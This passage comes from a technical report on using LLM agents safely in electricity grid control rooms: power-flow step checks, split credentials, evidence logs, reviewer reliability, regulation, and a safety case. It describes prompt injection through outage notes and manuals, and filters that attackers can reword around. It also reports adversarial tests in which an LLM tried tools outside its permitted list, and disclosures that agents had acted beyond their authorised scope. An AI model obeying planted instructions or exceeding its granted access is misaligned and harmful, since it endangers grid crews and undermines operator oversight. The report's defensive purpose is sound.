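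| Approval | A request that is wrong or incomplete |
| Measured against predicted | Immediate damage, or a wrong rating |

Rafy's study shows how much such a check depends on its network model. TwinGridShield ran a DC power flow for each proposed action and released none of the 421 unsafe ones. This result is weak evidence of safety, because Rafy used the same model, data and limits to decide which actions were unsafe and to check them. In a second experiment, Rafy gave the check slightly wrong information.

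| Error in the check's information | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads wrong by up to this much, in either direction | 1.9% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| True line ratings lower than the model's by this much | 10.2% | 16.9% | 30.1% |

The percentages in the rows are the share of truly unsafe actions that the check accepted. Load errors did less harm because some were too high and others too low, which partly cancelled them out. The rating errors all overstated how much power the lines could carry.

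Wrong ratings are especially troublesome because comparing measured with predicted flows cannot reveal them. A line can overheat even when its flow matches the prediction exactly. Utilities therefore need to audit ratings separately and leave a margin. In the 20 percent rating test, limits set 20 percent lower would have caught every unsafe action. They would also block some safe actions whenever the ratings were right, a drawback that Rafy mentions but did not measure. The experiment covered one action at a time and left out voltages and contingencies, so the error rates could be quite different on a real grid.

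When a solver does not converge, the grid may be close to voltage collapse, or the calculation may have started from a poor estimate. The software should reject the action until someone knows the cause. It can retry from a different starting point, but the agent should not be free to switch to the DC approximation, which leaves out the voltages that may be causing the failure.

The checker can miss errors when the agent chooses the wrong input. In 11 of 310 routine runs, the Greek assistant fetched the wrong data series, day, hour or number of records. In one case it used solar output when the question was about wind. Every figure it reported was a genuine tool result, so the checker accepted the answers. Mylonas and colleagues plan to add a list of easily confused sources that would make the assistant ask the user which one they mean. This is a sensible fix for known mix-ups, but it would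 not catch a wrong hour.

The checks also take time. In the Greek tests, they added 12 to 16 milliseconds to a request that typically took about two seconds, but they covered permissions and input formats, not power flow. Rafy's check usually took less than half a millisecond, but it involved just one DC calculation on 14 buses.

If each power flow takes 20 milliseconds, the 10,000 or so needed for one state of the French grid would take 200 seconds on one processor core, or 10 seconds on 20 cores. On 20 cores, simulating a four-step sequence in advance would take 40 seconds, plus 10 seconds before each command. This is fast enough for planned switching and for most overloads with a 30-minute limit.

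The larger problem is that the data ages during the check and the approval. If a reading is one minute old at the start, the check takes 10 seconds and an operator takes three minutes to approve, the command goes out on data more than four minutes old. The pseudocode therefore starts again after an approval, which cuts the age of the data to little more than a minute.

### Separate access for reading, advising and acting

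An agent can bypass every step check if it has another route to the equipment. Rafy proves that no released command can violate the limits in the model if three conditions hold: every command passes through the check, the equipment obeys only released commands, and the model predicts the next state exactly. The third condition is never quite true. The first two depend on access to the equipment, and a single forgotten maintenance account that can operate a breaker would violate both.

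A utility should use separate credentials for reading, advising and acting. The reading account can fetch measurements and documents but cannot change anything. The advising account can also write to drafts and to a marked area of the operator's display. The software that runs the step check should hold the acting credentials, and the LLM should never have them. The agent submits a request to this software, which sends the command only if the request passes. Where several agents work together, each needs its own accounts, or the one that reads emails will have the same permissions as the one that requests switching.

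AI laboratories disclosed in 2026 that some of their agents had acted outside their authorised scope on real computer systems. A utility should therefore not rely on an agent to stay within limits that its credentials allow it to exceed.

CISA recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI has no persistent connection into the control network. Where data must reach the business network, CISA prefers one-way transfer. Hardware can enforce this with a link that carries signals in only one direction. An agent that receives data through such a link can study outages and advise staff, but it can't mistakenly operate a breaker through that link, and neither can an attacker.

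The drawback is that the agent cannot request a newer reading. It has to wait for the next transfer, so transfers must be frequent enough for the job, and the agent must stop if one does not arrive. An agent that acts also needs a way to send commands into the control network. The safest is a separate gateway that accepts a short list of commands in a fixed format and runs the step check inside that network.

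One-way links send data outwards, so they do not keep it secret. Network diagrams and equipment operating records are valuable to attackers, and an agent that uses an outside LLM provider may pass them on to that provider. CISA advises owners to ask whether the vendor's system can run on the owner's premises, to control what data leaves, and to keep the ability to turn off AI features.

The guidance is stricter about using LLMs for control. It concludes that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. Safety here means physical safety. The main reasons are that AI can invent information and may be too unreliable to make critical decisions by itself. The guidance also advises owners to limit what AI can control without a person involved, and to consider established technology before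 AI.

This fits the evidence from the grid prototypes, but the guidance covers all kinds of infrastructure and leaves utilities to interpret which grid tasks count as safety decisions. Deciding that a line is dead and a crew may start work is clearly a safety decision. Ranking alarms may become one if an operator overlooks a danger at the bottom of the list. The guidance is also voluntary, unlike the NERC cyber-security standards.

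### Misleading instructions in notes and documents

An LLM receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, and it can mistake one for the other. Prompt injection attacks exploit this by hiding an instruction in material the agent will read, such as an outage note, a vendor's manual or an equipment description. The same mistake can happen without an attacker. A contractor's note that "the contingency study is already done" may refer to last year's job, but an agent could take it as a reason to skip this year's study.

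Filters that search for suspicious phrases offer limited protection. In Rafy's simulation, a filter stopped about half of the unsafe proposals and let 210 through. The exact share means little because Rafy chose both the attacks and the phrases the filter would recognise. But an attacker can reword an instruction, and a false procedure may contain no suspicious words. A power-flow check avoids this problem by testing what a command would do to the grid, whatever text led to it.

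The Greek tests used a real LLM and included 14 adversarial tasks, each run five times. In those runs, the LLM proposed 15 times to use a tool outside its permitted list, and the software blocked every attempt. No action went ahead without approval. This suggests that fixed controls can contain an LLM that someone has misled. But only one of the tasks hid an instruction in an equipment description, and a determined attacker would try many more variations.

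The grid checks also miss harmful actions that are physically acceptable. If a false note leads an agent to take a healthy line out of service on a quiet day, the grid may remain N-1 secure and every calculation will pass. Rafy acknowledges that the check cannot establish whether an action has a legitimate purpose. For a live command, software can require a matching work order from a system the agent cannot edit. This doesn't help if the work order is false, so someone must confirm unusual orders with the person who issued them.

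An agent that only gives advice issues no commands for software to block, so it needs a different protection. If ordinary code sets the verdict, as in *Grid-Mind*, a hidden instruction may still distort the LLM's explanation, but it cannot change the verdict shown on the screen.

Utilities can also limit how far a misleading instruction spreads. The LLM that reads an outage note should have no tools and should pass on only fixed fields, such as the equipment identifier, start, end and recall time, which code can then check. Yang and colleagues give every request its own workspace so that information from one cannot affect another. Long-term memory weakens this separation, so someone should review each lesson the agent saves before later runs use it.

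### What the evidence log must contain

The evidence log should let an engineer who was not there reconstruct what the agent read, did and tried to do. The software around the LLM has to write the log, because the LLM's own account may be wrong.

| Part of the log | Contents |
|---|---|
| Versions | LLM, instructions, step-check rules, network model and ratings |
| Inputs | Readings with their times, and documents with their sources |
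| Tool calls | Inputs, full results, duration and whether the solver converged |
| Checks | Every result, including blocked actions and the reason |
| Approvals | Who approved what and when, and what the screen showed |
| Outcome | Command sent, predicted and measured values, and any safe stop |
| Memory | Each lesson the agent saved, and the request it came from |

CISA adds that the AI should have its own identity in logs, separate from those of ordinary users and machines. Otherwise an investigator may not be able to tell whether a dispatcher or an agent opened a breaker. The Greek system also logs expired approvals and attempts to use an approval twice, which can reveal a fault or an attack even when the grid was not affected.

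Al-Refai and colleagues want such logs to be tamper-evident, so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. One method is to give each record a short digital fingerprint that also depends on the fingerprint before it:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, rₜ)

where rₜ is the new record and H is a function that gives a completely different result if any part of its input changes. If someone edits an old record, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. Rafy changed one past decision in a test log, and the verification failed as it should.

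Someone with full access could edit a record and then recalculate every fingerprint after it. The utility should therefore regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a system that neither the agent nor its administrators can change. Even then, the method proves only that a record is unaltered, and would not detect a wrong reading from a faulty meter.

Blocked actions deserve as much attention as completed ones because they show what the agent would have done without the checks. If blocked switching requests double after a vendor updates the LLM, the checks may still have caught everything dangerous, but they now have more errors to catch. CISA recommends setting thresholds at which a system returns to non-AI operation. A utility could set one for blocked actions and, when it is reached, withdraw the agent's permission to request switching until engineers find the cause.

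## Giving the operator a real chance to catch an error

The step check waits for a person's approval before an action that is hard to undo. That person may know things no database contains, such as that a crew is running late or that a substation meter has been reading low since Monday. They can also consider whether the action makes sense at all, which a power flow calculation can't determine. But approval doesn't protect the grid, and mainly determines who gets the blame, unless the reviewer has time to check, evidence that doesn't come from the agent alone, enough skill to recognise a mistake, and the freedom to refuse.

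### Why reviewers stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects it with several other problems. People who see an AI's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it. People who must approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. Programmers who supervise coding agents tend to treat an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will do, and a dispatcher could easily do the same with a switching plan.

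Reviewers also lose practice as software takes over their work. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that it applies to AI agents too. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice fatigue, and adding pauses that make them think. Their paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from programmers and chatbot users, so the size of the effect in a control room is uncertain.

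A more accurate agent can let more errors through if its reviewers get out of practice at catching them. Suppose an agent makes ten serious errors a month and its reviewers catch 90 percent, so one gets through. A new version makes four, but the reviewers now seldom see a mistake and catch only half, so two get through. A utility can keep its reviewers in practice by having them do some work without the agent, for example one outage request in twenty.

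### What operator studies have measured

The transmission operator TenneT uses an AI tool called GridOptions in its control room to recommend ways to relieve overloaded lines over the next 24 hours. The tool uses an optimiser, not an LLM, and shows several plans with evidence for and against each. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with all eight of its users, who are senior operators. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Nobody failed, although four asked for help, and the average score was 90 out of 100. Trust in AI tools averaged 69. Three operators also rated their workload as minimal, but the researchers had chosen two of them for their excellent results on the tasks.

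The study is good evidence that operators can use the tool. It cannot show whether they would notice bad advice, because the test included none, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge. They add that results might differ in a more stressful situation.

In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) at PNNL describe a more demanding test for a neural network that recommends actions after a contingency analysis. The test measures how long an operator takes, how much the operator changes on the grid and how far the grid still exceeds its limits afterwards. A body sensor also records variation in the time between heartbeats, which falls as mental workload rises. Scoring the remaining limit violations is sensible because most overloads have several acceptable remedies. The pilot had only one participant, so it demonstrates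 the method but shows little about operators in general.

Studies of similar work suggest that the effects vary by person and by task. *Training SONAR spatial interpretation using virtual reality* found over-reliance in only some of its participants. It also describes an earlier 30-minute submarine simulation in which automated assistance improved some judgements but reduced participants' awareness of the overall situation. An average score can hide these differences, so a utility should check results by operator and by type of task.

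Users' confidence is a poor measure of their performance. In *Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system* (2026), 18 people treated simulated trauma patients with software that suggested next steps, and seven others worked without it. Several software users felt more confident, but the study detected no objective improvement in performance. Workload was almost the same, at 35.0 with the software and 34.7 without. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit, but operators' praise for an agent in a survey is clearly weak evidence of whether they would catch its mistakes.

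### Alarms and time pressure

A control room can receive 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, according to Kroposki's slides, *Generative AI for Grid Operations*. In *Global Power System Transformation Research Topic 3*, Kelly (2024) expects the data to keep growing while the number of operators stays about the same and experienced staff leave. Kelly divides operators' work into making sense of events, deciding and acting. Too much data mainly harms the first by making it hard for operators to identify what has happened and why.

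This is a good reason to let an agent sort alarms, but sorting also makes over-reliance hard to detect. An operator who sees only the top ten alarms cannot tell whether any of the other 990 should have ranked higher. Fixed rules should therefore keep certain alarms visible whatever the agent does, and the display should show how many others are hidden.

*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) bases its designs on two control-room sessions in which TenneT operators were asked to think aloud. As an event approaches, its forecast becomes more certain but operators have less time to respond. The paper therefore proposes a single plan for real-time work, a set of staged plans for later the same day, and groups of plans for different weather forecasts a day ahead. The sessions did not test whether these designs help operators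 catch errors.

### Recognition-primed decisions

Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model, published in 1993, describes how experienced people make decisions under time pressure. They recognise the situation as a familiar type, recall an action that suits it, and imagine carrying it out. If they foresee no problem, they act. Otherwise they adjust the action or try another. They seldom list and compare every option. Kroposki applies this model to control rooms, where an alarm or contingency reminds the operator of a similar case. The operator runs a study, and then redispatches generation or follows an operating instruction.

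Recognition is fast, but it fails when a new situation only looks like an old one. E.ON Netz had safely switched off the line over the Ems before 2006, but the flows were different that night. An agent that shows a similar past outage should therefore also show what has changed since, such as demand, other lines out of service and protection settings, because the old case alone mostly makes the operator more confident.

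A confident recommendation can also replace the operator's own diagnosis. When there is time, the display should show the measurements and prompt the operator to name the problem before showing the agent's advice. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes such "cognitive forcing functions" as attempts to reduce over-reliance by making people reflect. The real-time design by Koster and colleagues includes a quick version, in which the operator first tells the AI which region to consider and how long it may search, and then chooses from the results.

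The model also suggests that operators in a hurry will often take the first workable plan on a list. Code, rather than the LLM, should therefore rank the plans by their calculated results.

### What belongs on the approval screen

One of Kroposki's slides shows a design to avoid. In it, the alarm dashboard SEA-IT reports that lines are overloading and shows a yes/no prompt to rerun the power flow, then reports falling frequency and shows another to redispatch generation. The operator approves both with the same keystroke, although a calculation cannot harm the grid and a change in generation can. The slide may omit details of the real display. Still, an agent should run harmless calculations without asking, because each unnecessary question makes the next approval more habitual.

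*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes a better arrangement for relieving overloads. The dispatcher receives a recommended action with its predicted effect and the AI's confidence, and can accept it, ask for more information, or look for another action, for example by running a power flow manually.

The screen below is for the town with three lines. The agent has closed C and is requesting permission to open B. The work order, times and forecasts are invented.

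| On the screen | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended step | Open line B at both ends; step 2 of 2 in work order 4417 |
| Current measurements and their age | A, B and C carry 60 MW each, read 15 seconds ago; separate meters in the town show 180 MW |
| Predicted state after this step | A and C carry 90 MW each |
| Worst contingency | Loss of A or C puts 180 MW on the other, against a limit of 200; forecast peak demand is 190 |
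| Supporting calculation | Power flow and N-1 analysis, all converged, with a link to inputs and results |
| Alternatives | Do the work tonight, at about 120 MW; keep B in service |
| Consequence of waiting | None for the grid, which is secure now; the crew loses its slot in 30 minutes |

If the agent had asked to open B before closing C, the fourth row would show the danger, and the second row would show if a load reading was outdated. An operator could see either problem without following the agent's reasoning.

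The last row shows how much time the operator has to check. In this case, the safest response to any doubt is to wait. If a line were overloaded, the row might instead show that protection will trip it in 12 minutes, and the operator would then need to prepare a conventional remedy while checking the agent's.

Ordinary code should fill in these rows from tool results. The LLM can add an explanation underneath, clearly labelled as its own. The screen should also show the original request word for word, so a reviewer can spot an approval request that covers only part of it, as happened in the Greek tests.

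A confidence figure is useful only if it tracks the agent's real errors. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, eight people labelled images with two classifiers that were each right 80 percent of the time. In the first round of experiments, people made fewer mistakes about when to rely on the classifier that was better at judging its own ability. The experiment was small and did not involve grid work. Before a utility shows operators a confidence figure of 95 percent, it should check that about 95 percent of the agent's answers with that figure are correct.

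### Five hundred approvals a night

Suppose an agent produces 500 items a night, about the number of next-day outage requests that California's agents analyse. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes 16.7 hours, or about five and a half hours each for three reviewers. If the utility has only one reviewer for four hours, that person can check 120 items properly or glance at all 500 for about 29 seconds each.

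The outcomes depend on how many errors the reviewer sees and catches. If the night's items contain E serious errors, a share s of them is among the reviewed items, and the reviewer catches a share d of those, the number that get through is

E(1 − sd)

The table assumes ten serious errors, of which a reviewer catches 90 percent in two minutes but only 30 percent in 29 seconds.

| Choice | Review time | Errors among reviewed items | Errors let through |
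|---|---|---|---|
| All 500, two minutes each | 16.7 hours | 10 | 1.0 |
| All 500, 29 seconds each | 4 hours | 10 | 7.0 |
| 120 at random | 4 hours | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| The 120 riskiest, with a good ranking | 4 hours | 8 | 2.8 |
| The 120 riskiest, with a bad ranking | 4 hours | 1 | 9.1 |
| The 100 riskiest and 20 others at random | 4 hours | 7.15 | 3.6 |

Sorting by risk is best if the ranking is good, but worse than a random sample if the ranking puts fewer than 24 percent of the errors among the top 120. This can happen if the agent ranks its own work, because it may rate its worst mistakes as safe. Ordinary code should rank the items instead, using facts such as the number of overlapping outages, how close the worst contingency comes to a limit, and whether a conventional study gives a different result from the agent's.

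The mixed choice in the last row lets through slightly more errors than the good ranking, but its random checks help show whether the ranking is good. The calculation assumes that seven errors are among the 100 riskiest items and three are among the other 400. Over 30 nights, the random checks cover 600 low-risk items and should find about four errors. If they find none, the low-risk items could still contain up to about two errors a night, at 95 percent confidence.

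*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approving each decision turns into rubber-stamping as the volume grows, and recommends individual approval only where the stakes are high. Its claim that nobody can approve every action of an agent on a long task is too pessimistic for live switching. A maintenance job may need only a dozen operations over an hour, and staff can approve each one if the agent does not also ask them about every calculation.

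### What RAND's simulations tested

RAND's finding that grid performance slipped as more operators gained AI comes from a working paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025). The "operators" in the paper are power generators and load aggregators, which supply electricity to consumers. The model includes no control-room staff and no LLM, so the finding doesn't show what happens when control rooms adopt agents.

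Players take turns to change how much they generate or consume. A player chooses action a with probability

Pr(a) = exp(T u(a)) / Σ exp(T u(a′))

where u(a) is the payoff, which includes a penalty for any gap between generation and demand, and T sets how strongly the player favours high payoffs. The sum covers every action the player can consider. Players with AI could consider all possible actions, while the others could consider only those close to their present one.

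Each case had 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds. With three AI-equipped generators and three AI-equipped aggregators, the total payoff rose quickly and stayed fairly stable. With six or more of each, it rose even faster, but in more of the runs it then fell to a much worse level. Every player occasionally makes a bad choice, and the others can offset it if that player is limited to small steps. A player with a wide range of choices can make a mistake too large for the others to correct. The other advantages given to AI players, such as faster decisions and more reliable communications, did not cause such a fall.

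RAND's popular account says that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the unexpected moves, but in the model they could not move far enough to compensate. The model defines "performance" as total payoff and leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures. The paper has not had formal peer review, and its authors could not fully reproduce the earlier model they built on.

Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight, but no one in their model reviews decisions, so the simulations cannot show that oversight helps. They better support limiting the size of each action. When the researchers confined AI players to small steps, the fall disappeared, although the total payoff settled below that of runs with only a few AI players. A utility that limits how much generation an agent can propose to move at once may likewise lose some efficiency.

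### How far to rely on human authority

Most designers of grid agents treat the operator's authority as the main safeguard. Picault and Goubet, for example, require expert validation for agents that run grid studies. This makes sense because an operator can refuse an action for a reason nobody coded, telephone the substation, and answer to a regulator afterwards. In the study on a 2,000-bus grid, the researchers' oversight caught most of the listed errors.

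*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as one more control that can fail, and lists causes including automation bias, workload, incomplete information and approvals at the wrong point in the work. It therefore calls for direct tests of when review happens, how well it works and how it fails.

The case for testing is stronger for routine approvals. In the 2,000-bus study, the researchers had written the criteria themselves and spent days on the work, whereas a reviewer of routine approvals didn't write the criteria and has two minutes per item. The operator should still keep the veto, because a reviewer who catches half of the errors is useful, provided the utility doesn't assume that the reviewer catches them all.

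A utility can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting some. Staff add wrong recommendations to the nightly queue, and software stops those recommendations from going any further. For live switching, staff run the test in a training simulator. Reviewers know that tests happen but not when. If they catch 45 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 78 and 97 percent. The result applies only to errors like the planted ones, so these should include plausible mistakes, such as using an outdated load figure or choosing the wrong one of two similar lines.

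The test should also measure how well reviewers do without the agent. Suppose they find 80 percent of hidden outage conflicts by themselves, but only 60 percent when the agent has wrongly reported that there are none. The agent is then making the review worse when its report is wrong, which is when the review matters most, so the utility should have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's. It should repeat the test every few months, because the reviewers' skills may fade even if the agent stays the same.

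## Meeting the rules, making the safety case and releasing in stages

Regulators wrote most of the binding rules for control rooms before LLM agents existed. The rules apply to tasks such as studying contingencies or isolating a line, whether a person or an agent does them. Most documents that mention AI are either guidance or laws whose main duties take effect later.

| Rule or document | Status in October 2026 | Relevance to an LLM agent |
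|---|---|---|
| NERC standards on operations and certification | Binding in the US | Real-time studies, operating limits, certified staff |
| NERC's cyber-security (CIP) standards | Binding in the US | Access, sensitive information, changes to software |
| US workplace rule 29 CFR 1910.269 | Binding | Isolation, testing and earthing before line work |
| New York's order on AI | Binding on utilities there | Inventory and regular reports |
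| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law, starting on 2 December 2027 | Safety components in electricity supply |
| Ofgem's AI guidance (UK) | Guidance | Governance, risk and staff skills |
| NERC's white paper on AI | Guidance | Use of AI in real-time operations |
| SAFERai.power | Voluntary, in development | Risk assessment before deployment |

NERC's white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations* (2024), treats AI as an aid to operators and discusses the risks of relying on it. The nearest thing to a 2026 successor is SAFERai.power, an EPRI initiative with NERC, PJM and more than 20 other organisations as founding members. According to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*, it will produce a framework of failure modes and autonomy levels, evidence templates, and an open-source assessment toolkit. Because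 the founding members also include Microsoft and NVIDIA, which sell AI products, utilities should check that the finished templates require vendors to disclose error rates as well as describe their safeguards.

Texas RE, the regional reliability body for most of Texas, rates AI as a moderate risk. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a talk for Texas RE, Dziho (2026) advises companies to have people review AI recommendations and to fit AI into the existing NERC and CIP frameworks. This advice is a sensible start, but those frameworks leave some gaps.

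### Operating limits, certified operators and responsibility

NERC's standard TOP-001 requires each transmission operator to ensure a real-time assessment of the grid at least every 30 minutes, and to start relieving any breach of an operating limit that the assessment reveals. The standard does not prescribe the software, so an agent may run the assessment. But if the agent reports "secure" after a power flow calculation that did not converge, the operator has probably failed to make the assessment.

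TOP-010 requires a monitor that alerts operators when their alarm processor fails. Such a monitor would have helped FirstEnergy in 2003. An agent that sorts alarms can fail while the alarm processor still works, so a utility should monitor the agent too, even if no auditor asks for it.

PER-003 requires companies to staff real-time positions with people who hold a NERC certificate. NERC defines an "Operating Instruction" as a command by operating personnel and excludes discussion of possible options. An agent's recommendation is therefore an option until a person issues it as a command. The definition does not fit an agent that executes alone, because no person gives the command.

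The company remains responsible when an operator follows an agent's advice. NERC's standards place duties on registered companies, and a vendor contract may let a utility recover money but cannot transfer those duties. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) leaves open whether an AI-driven violation brings the same enforcement as a human one, and notes that companies risk substantial penalties for unintentional violations. The factors in NERC's sanction guidelines include whether the company reported the violation itself, cooperated with investigators and had a compliance programme. A utility is therefore in a better position if it can show what its agent read and what the approver saw, rather than only the approver's signature.

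NERC wrote these standards to protect the grid. Crew safety falls under other law, including the US workplace rule 29 CFR 1910.269, which makes employers responsible for isolating, tagging, testing and earthing a line before employees work on it as dead. The rule applies in the same way if an agent drafted the switching order.

### Cyber-security rules and access for agents

The CIP standards mainly cover computer systems whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. An agent that can operate a breaker almost certainly meets this test. One that drafts next week's orders on a business computer probably does not, though it may still handle protected information.

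CIP-004-7 requires companies to control access to such information. In *Access Management for BES Cyber System Information*, another Texas RE talk, Barber (2026) explains that the definition excludes isolated details such as a single device name or IP address. But an agent can gather many such details into one prompt, and together they may help an attacker. According to *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a post by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, FERC staff flagged access by AI tools under the same standard in lessons from their 2026 audits.

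Some people in the industry have suggested rewriting CIP-004 so that agents could be granted electronic access much as trained and vetted staff are. A post on Energy Central opposes this on the grounds that nobody can definitively audit an LLM or be sure that a fixed fault will not return in another form. It concludes that an agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the high-voltage grid. The objection to treating agents as staff is sound, since background checks and training courses cannot assess software. The argument is weaker against an agent that can only read data or write drafts, because separate software can limit what the agent does without an audit of the LLM.

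The standards are changing. CIP-003-9, on security management, took effect on 1 April 2026, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter April 2026* (2026). CIP-012-2, on communications between control centres, took effect on 1 July, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter July 2026* (2026). In March, FERC (2026) approved CIP-003-10 and the version that will replace it, CIP-003-11, which strengthens protection for systems rated low impact. A utility planning an agent for such a system should design it to meet CIP-003-11.

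Attacks on AI tools ranked only 18th in a survey of security risks shown in Texas RE's *CIP Roadmap* (2026), below old equipment and insecure protocols. The survey covered attacks, so the ranking does not show how often agents make mistakes.

### New York's inquiry and the missing records

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their use of AI every six months. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reports that the first filings are due within 60 days, or by about mid-November. So far the commission has only requested information, although Utility Dive (2026) calls this an audit. Utilities must list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks. It will then consider what further regulation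 is needed.

The order's definition of an AI system includes software that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", so it covers agents that only advise, as well as ordinary load forecasting. A useful inventory would therefore also record each LLM agent's authority level, the tools it can call and what its accounts can change. Otherwise the inventory may not distinguish an agent that summarises outage notes from one that can operate a breaker.

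Other states are asking similar questions. Arizona's regulator has asked utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned in October for an inquiry that would cover how much human oversight each AI system has.

These inquiries may show that utilities lack the necessary records. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) claims that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why. This is one person's judgement rather than a survey result, but it is plausible because New York's regulators still find the extent of AI use in their state unclear. A utility can test its records by asking an engineer who was not involved in one of last month's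 requests to reconstruct the action sequence from the evidence log.

The engineer does not need to make the agent repeat the same steps, because a complete log shows what it read and did even if a second run would differ. *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) explains that AI systems are hard to reproduce because their behaviour depends on nondeterministic models as well as on data, configurations and policies. Establishing why the agent made a choice is harder, because an LLM's account of its own choice may be wrong. An investigator can more reliably establish which figures and rules the approver relied on.

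### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to be used as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. The Act's recitals describe such components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. An agent that decides whether a line is safe to work on is probably a safety component, while one that summarises outage requests probably is not.

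An agent that drafts switching orders is harder to classify, because the work is clerical but an error could kill someone. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work. A utility needs legal advice before it relies on that exemption.

The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026. An amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as power-grid operation, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU product-safety law already covers. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Once the duties start, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, build in logging and allow for human oversight, and deployers must assign competent people to that oversight. European transmission operators already have to follow the EU's binding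 rules on contingency analysis, whether or not they use an agent.

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, published *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* in 2025. This voluntary guidance covers governance, risk and staff skills. Existing licence conditions and safety law still apply. A utility could follow the guidance fully without having any evidence that its agent writes safe switching orders.

### A safety case for drafting switching orders

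A safety case fills this gap. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The example below covers an agent that drafts maintenance switching orders for engineers to correct and sign. Each utility would have to replace the numbers with its own.

The **top claim** of the safety case is that the agent, within its operating conditions, does not raise the rate of dangerous errors in signed switching orders above the rate for orders staff write by hand.

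**Operating conditions.** The agent may draft an order only if:

- the job is planned maintenance on a single line or transformer at a listed substation, and the utility has a standard template for it;
- at least two working days remain before the work;
- the substation diagram agrees with the breaker and switch positions in the EMS;
- no storm warning or grid emergency is in force;
- a qualified engineer and a second reviewer are available;
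- the agent has no account that can operate equipment.

ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, takes a similar approach. According to Al-Refai and colleagues, it emphasises that designers should define the conditions in which a system may run, detect when it has left them and trigger a safe fallback. Here the fallback is for an engineer to write the order by hand. Ordinary code should check the conditions, because an LLM may classify an unusual job as close enough to a listed one.

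**Hazards, sub-claims and evidence.**

| Hazard | Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source of voltage stays connected to the work site | Each draft isolates every recorded source | A network trace by code; tests with one isolation point removed | A generator is missing from the records |
| Operations are in a dangerous order | No draft that breaks a written switching rule reaches a reviewer | A simulation of every draft; tests with swapped steps | Some rules exist only in engineers' heads |
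| The draft names the wrong equipment | Identifiers match in the request, diagram and draft | A comparison by code; tests with similar names | The request itself names the wrong line |
| A step leaves the grid insecure | Every intermediate state is N-1 secure or has an approved exception | Power flow and contingency analysis of each state | The forecast for the day is wrong |
| The grid changes after the signature | Nobody starts work from an outdated order | A check of positions and the order's version on the day | Something changes during the switching |
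| Someone re-energises the line too early | Each draft requires every crew's release and the removal of every earth | A comparison with the list of permits, tags and earths | A crew never registered |
| Reviewers approve a dangerous draft | They catch at least 75 percent of the dangerous errors that code misses | Planted errors every few months | Real errors are harder to spot |

None of the sub-claims uses overall accuracy, which can hide dangerous misses.

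The 75 percent figure comes from comparing the agent with staff. Suppose staff make a dangerous error in 0.5 percent of the orders they write, and reviewers catch 90 percent of those errors. Then 0.05 percent of signed orders, or 1 in 2,000, contain one. If the agent makes dangerous errors in 2 percent of its drafts and code catches 90 percent of them, 0.2 percent of the drafts still contain one when they reach a reviewer. With m as the share of these that reviewers miss, the agent is no worse than staff if

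0.2% × m ≤ 0.05%

so m can be at most 25 percent. If reviewers catch 90 percent of the agent's remaining errors, as they do with staff, only 1 signed order in 5,000 contains a dangerous error. If they trust the agent too much and catch 60 percent, the figure is 1 in 1,250, and the top claim is false.

This comparison is biased toward the agent because only its drafts go through the code checks. If staff drafts went through the same checks with the same results, only 1 signed order in 20,000 would contain a dangerous error. In this example the improvement comes from the checks, and orders drafted by the agent are less safe than staff orders would be with the same checks. A utility should build the checks first and use them on every order. It can then decide whether the time the agent saves justifies the added risk, and it should state its chosen baseline in the safety case.

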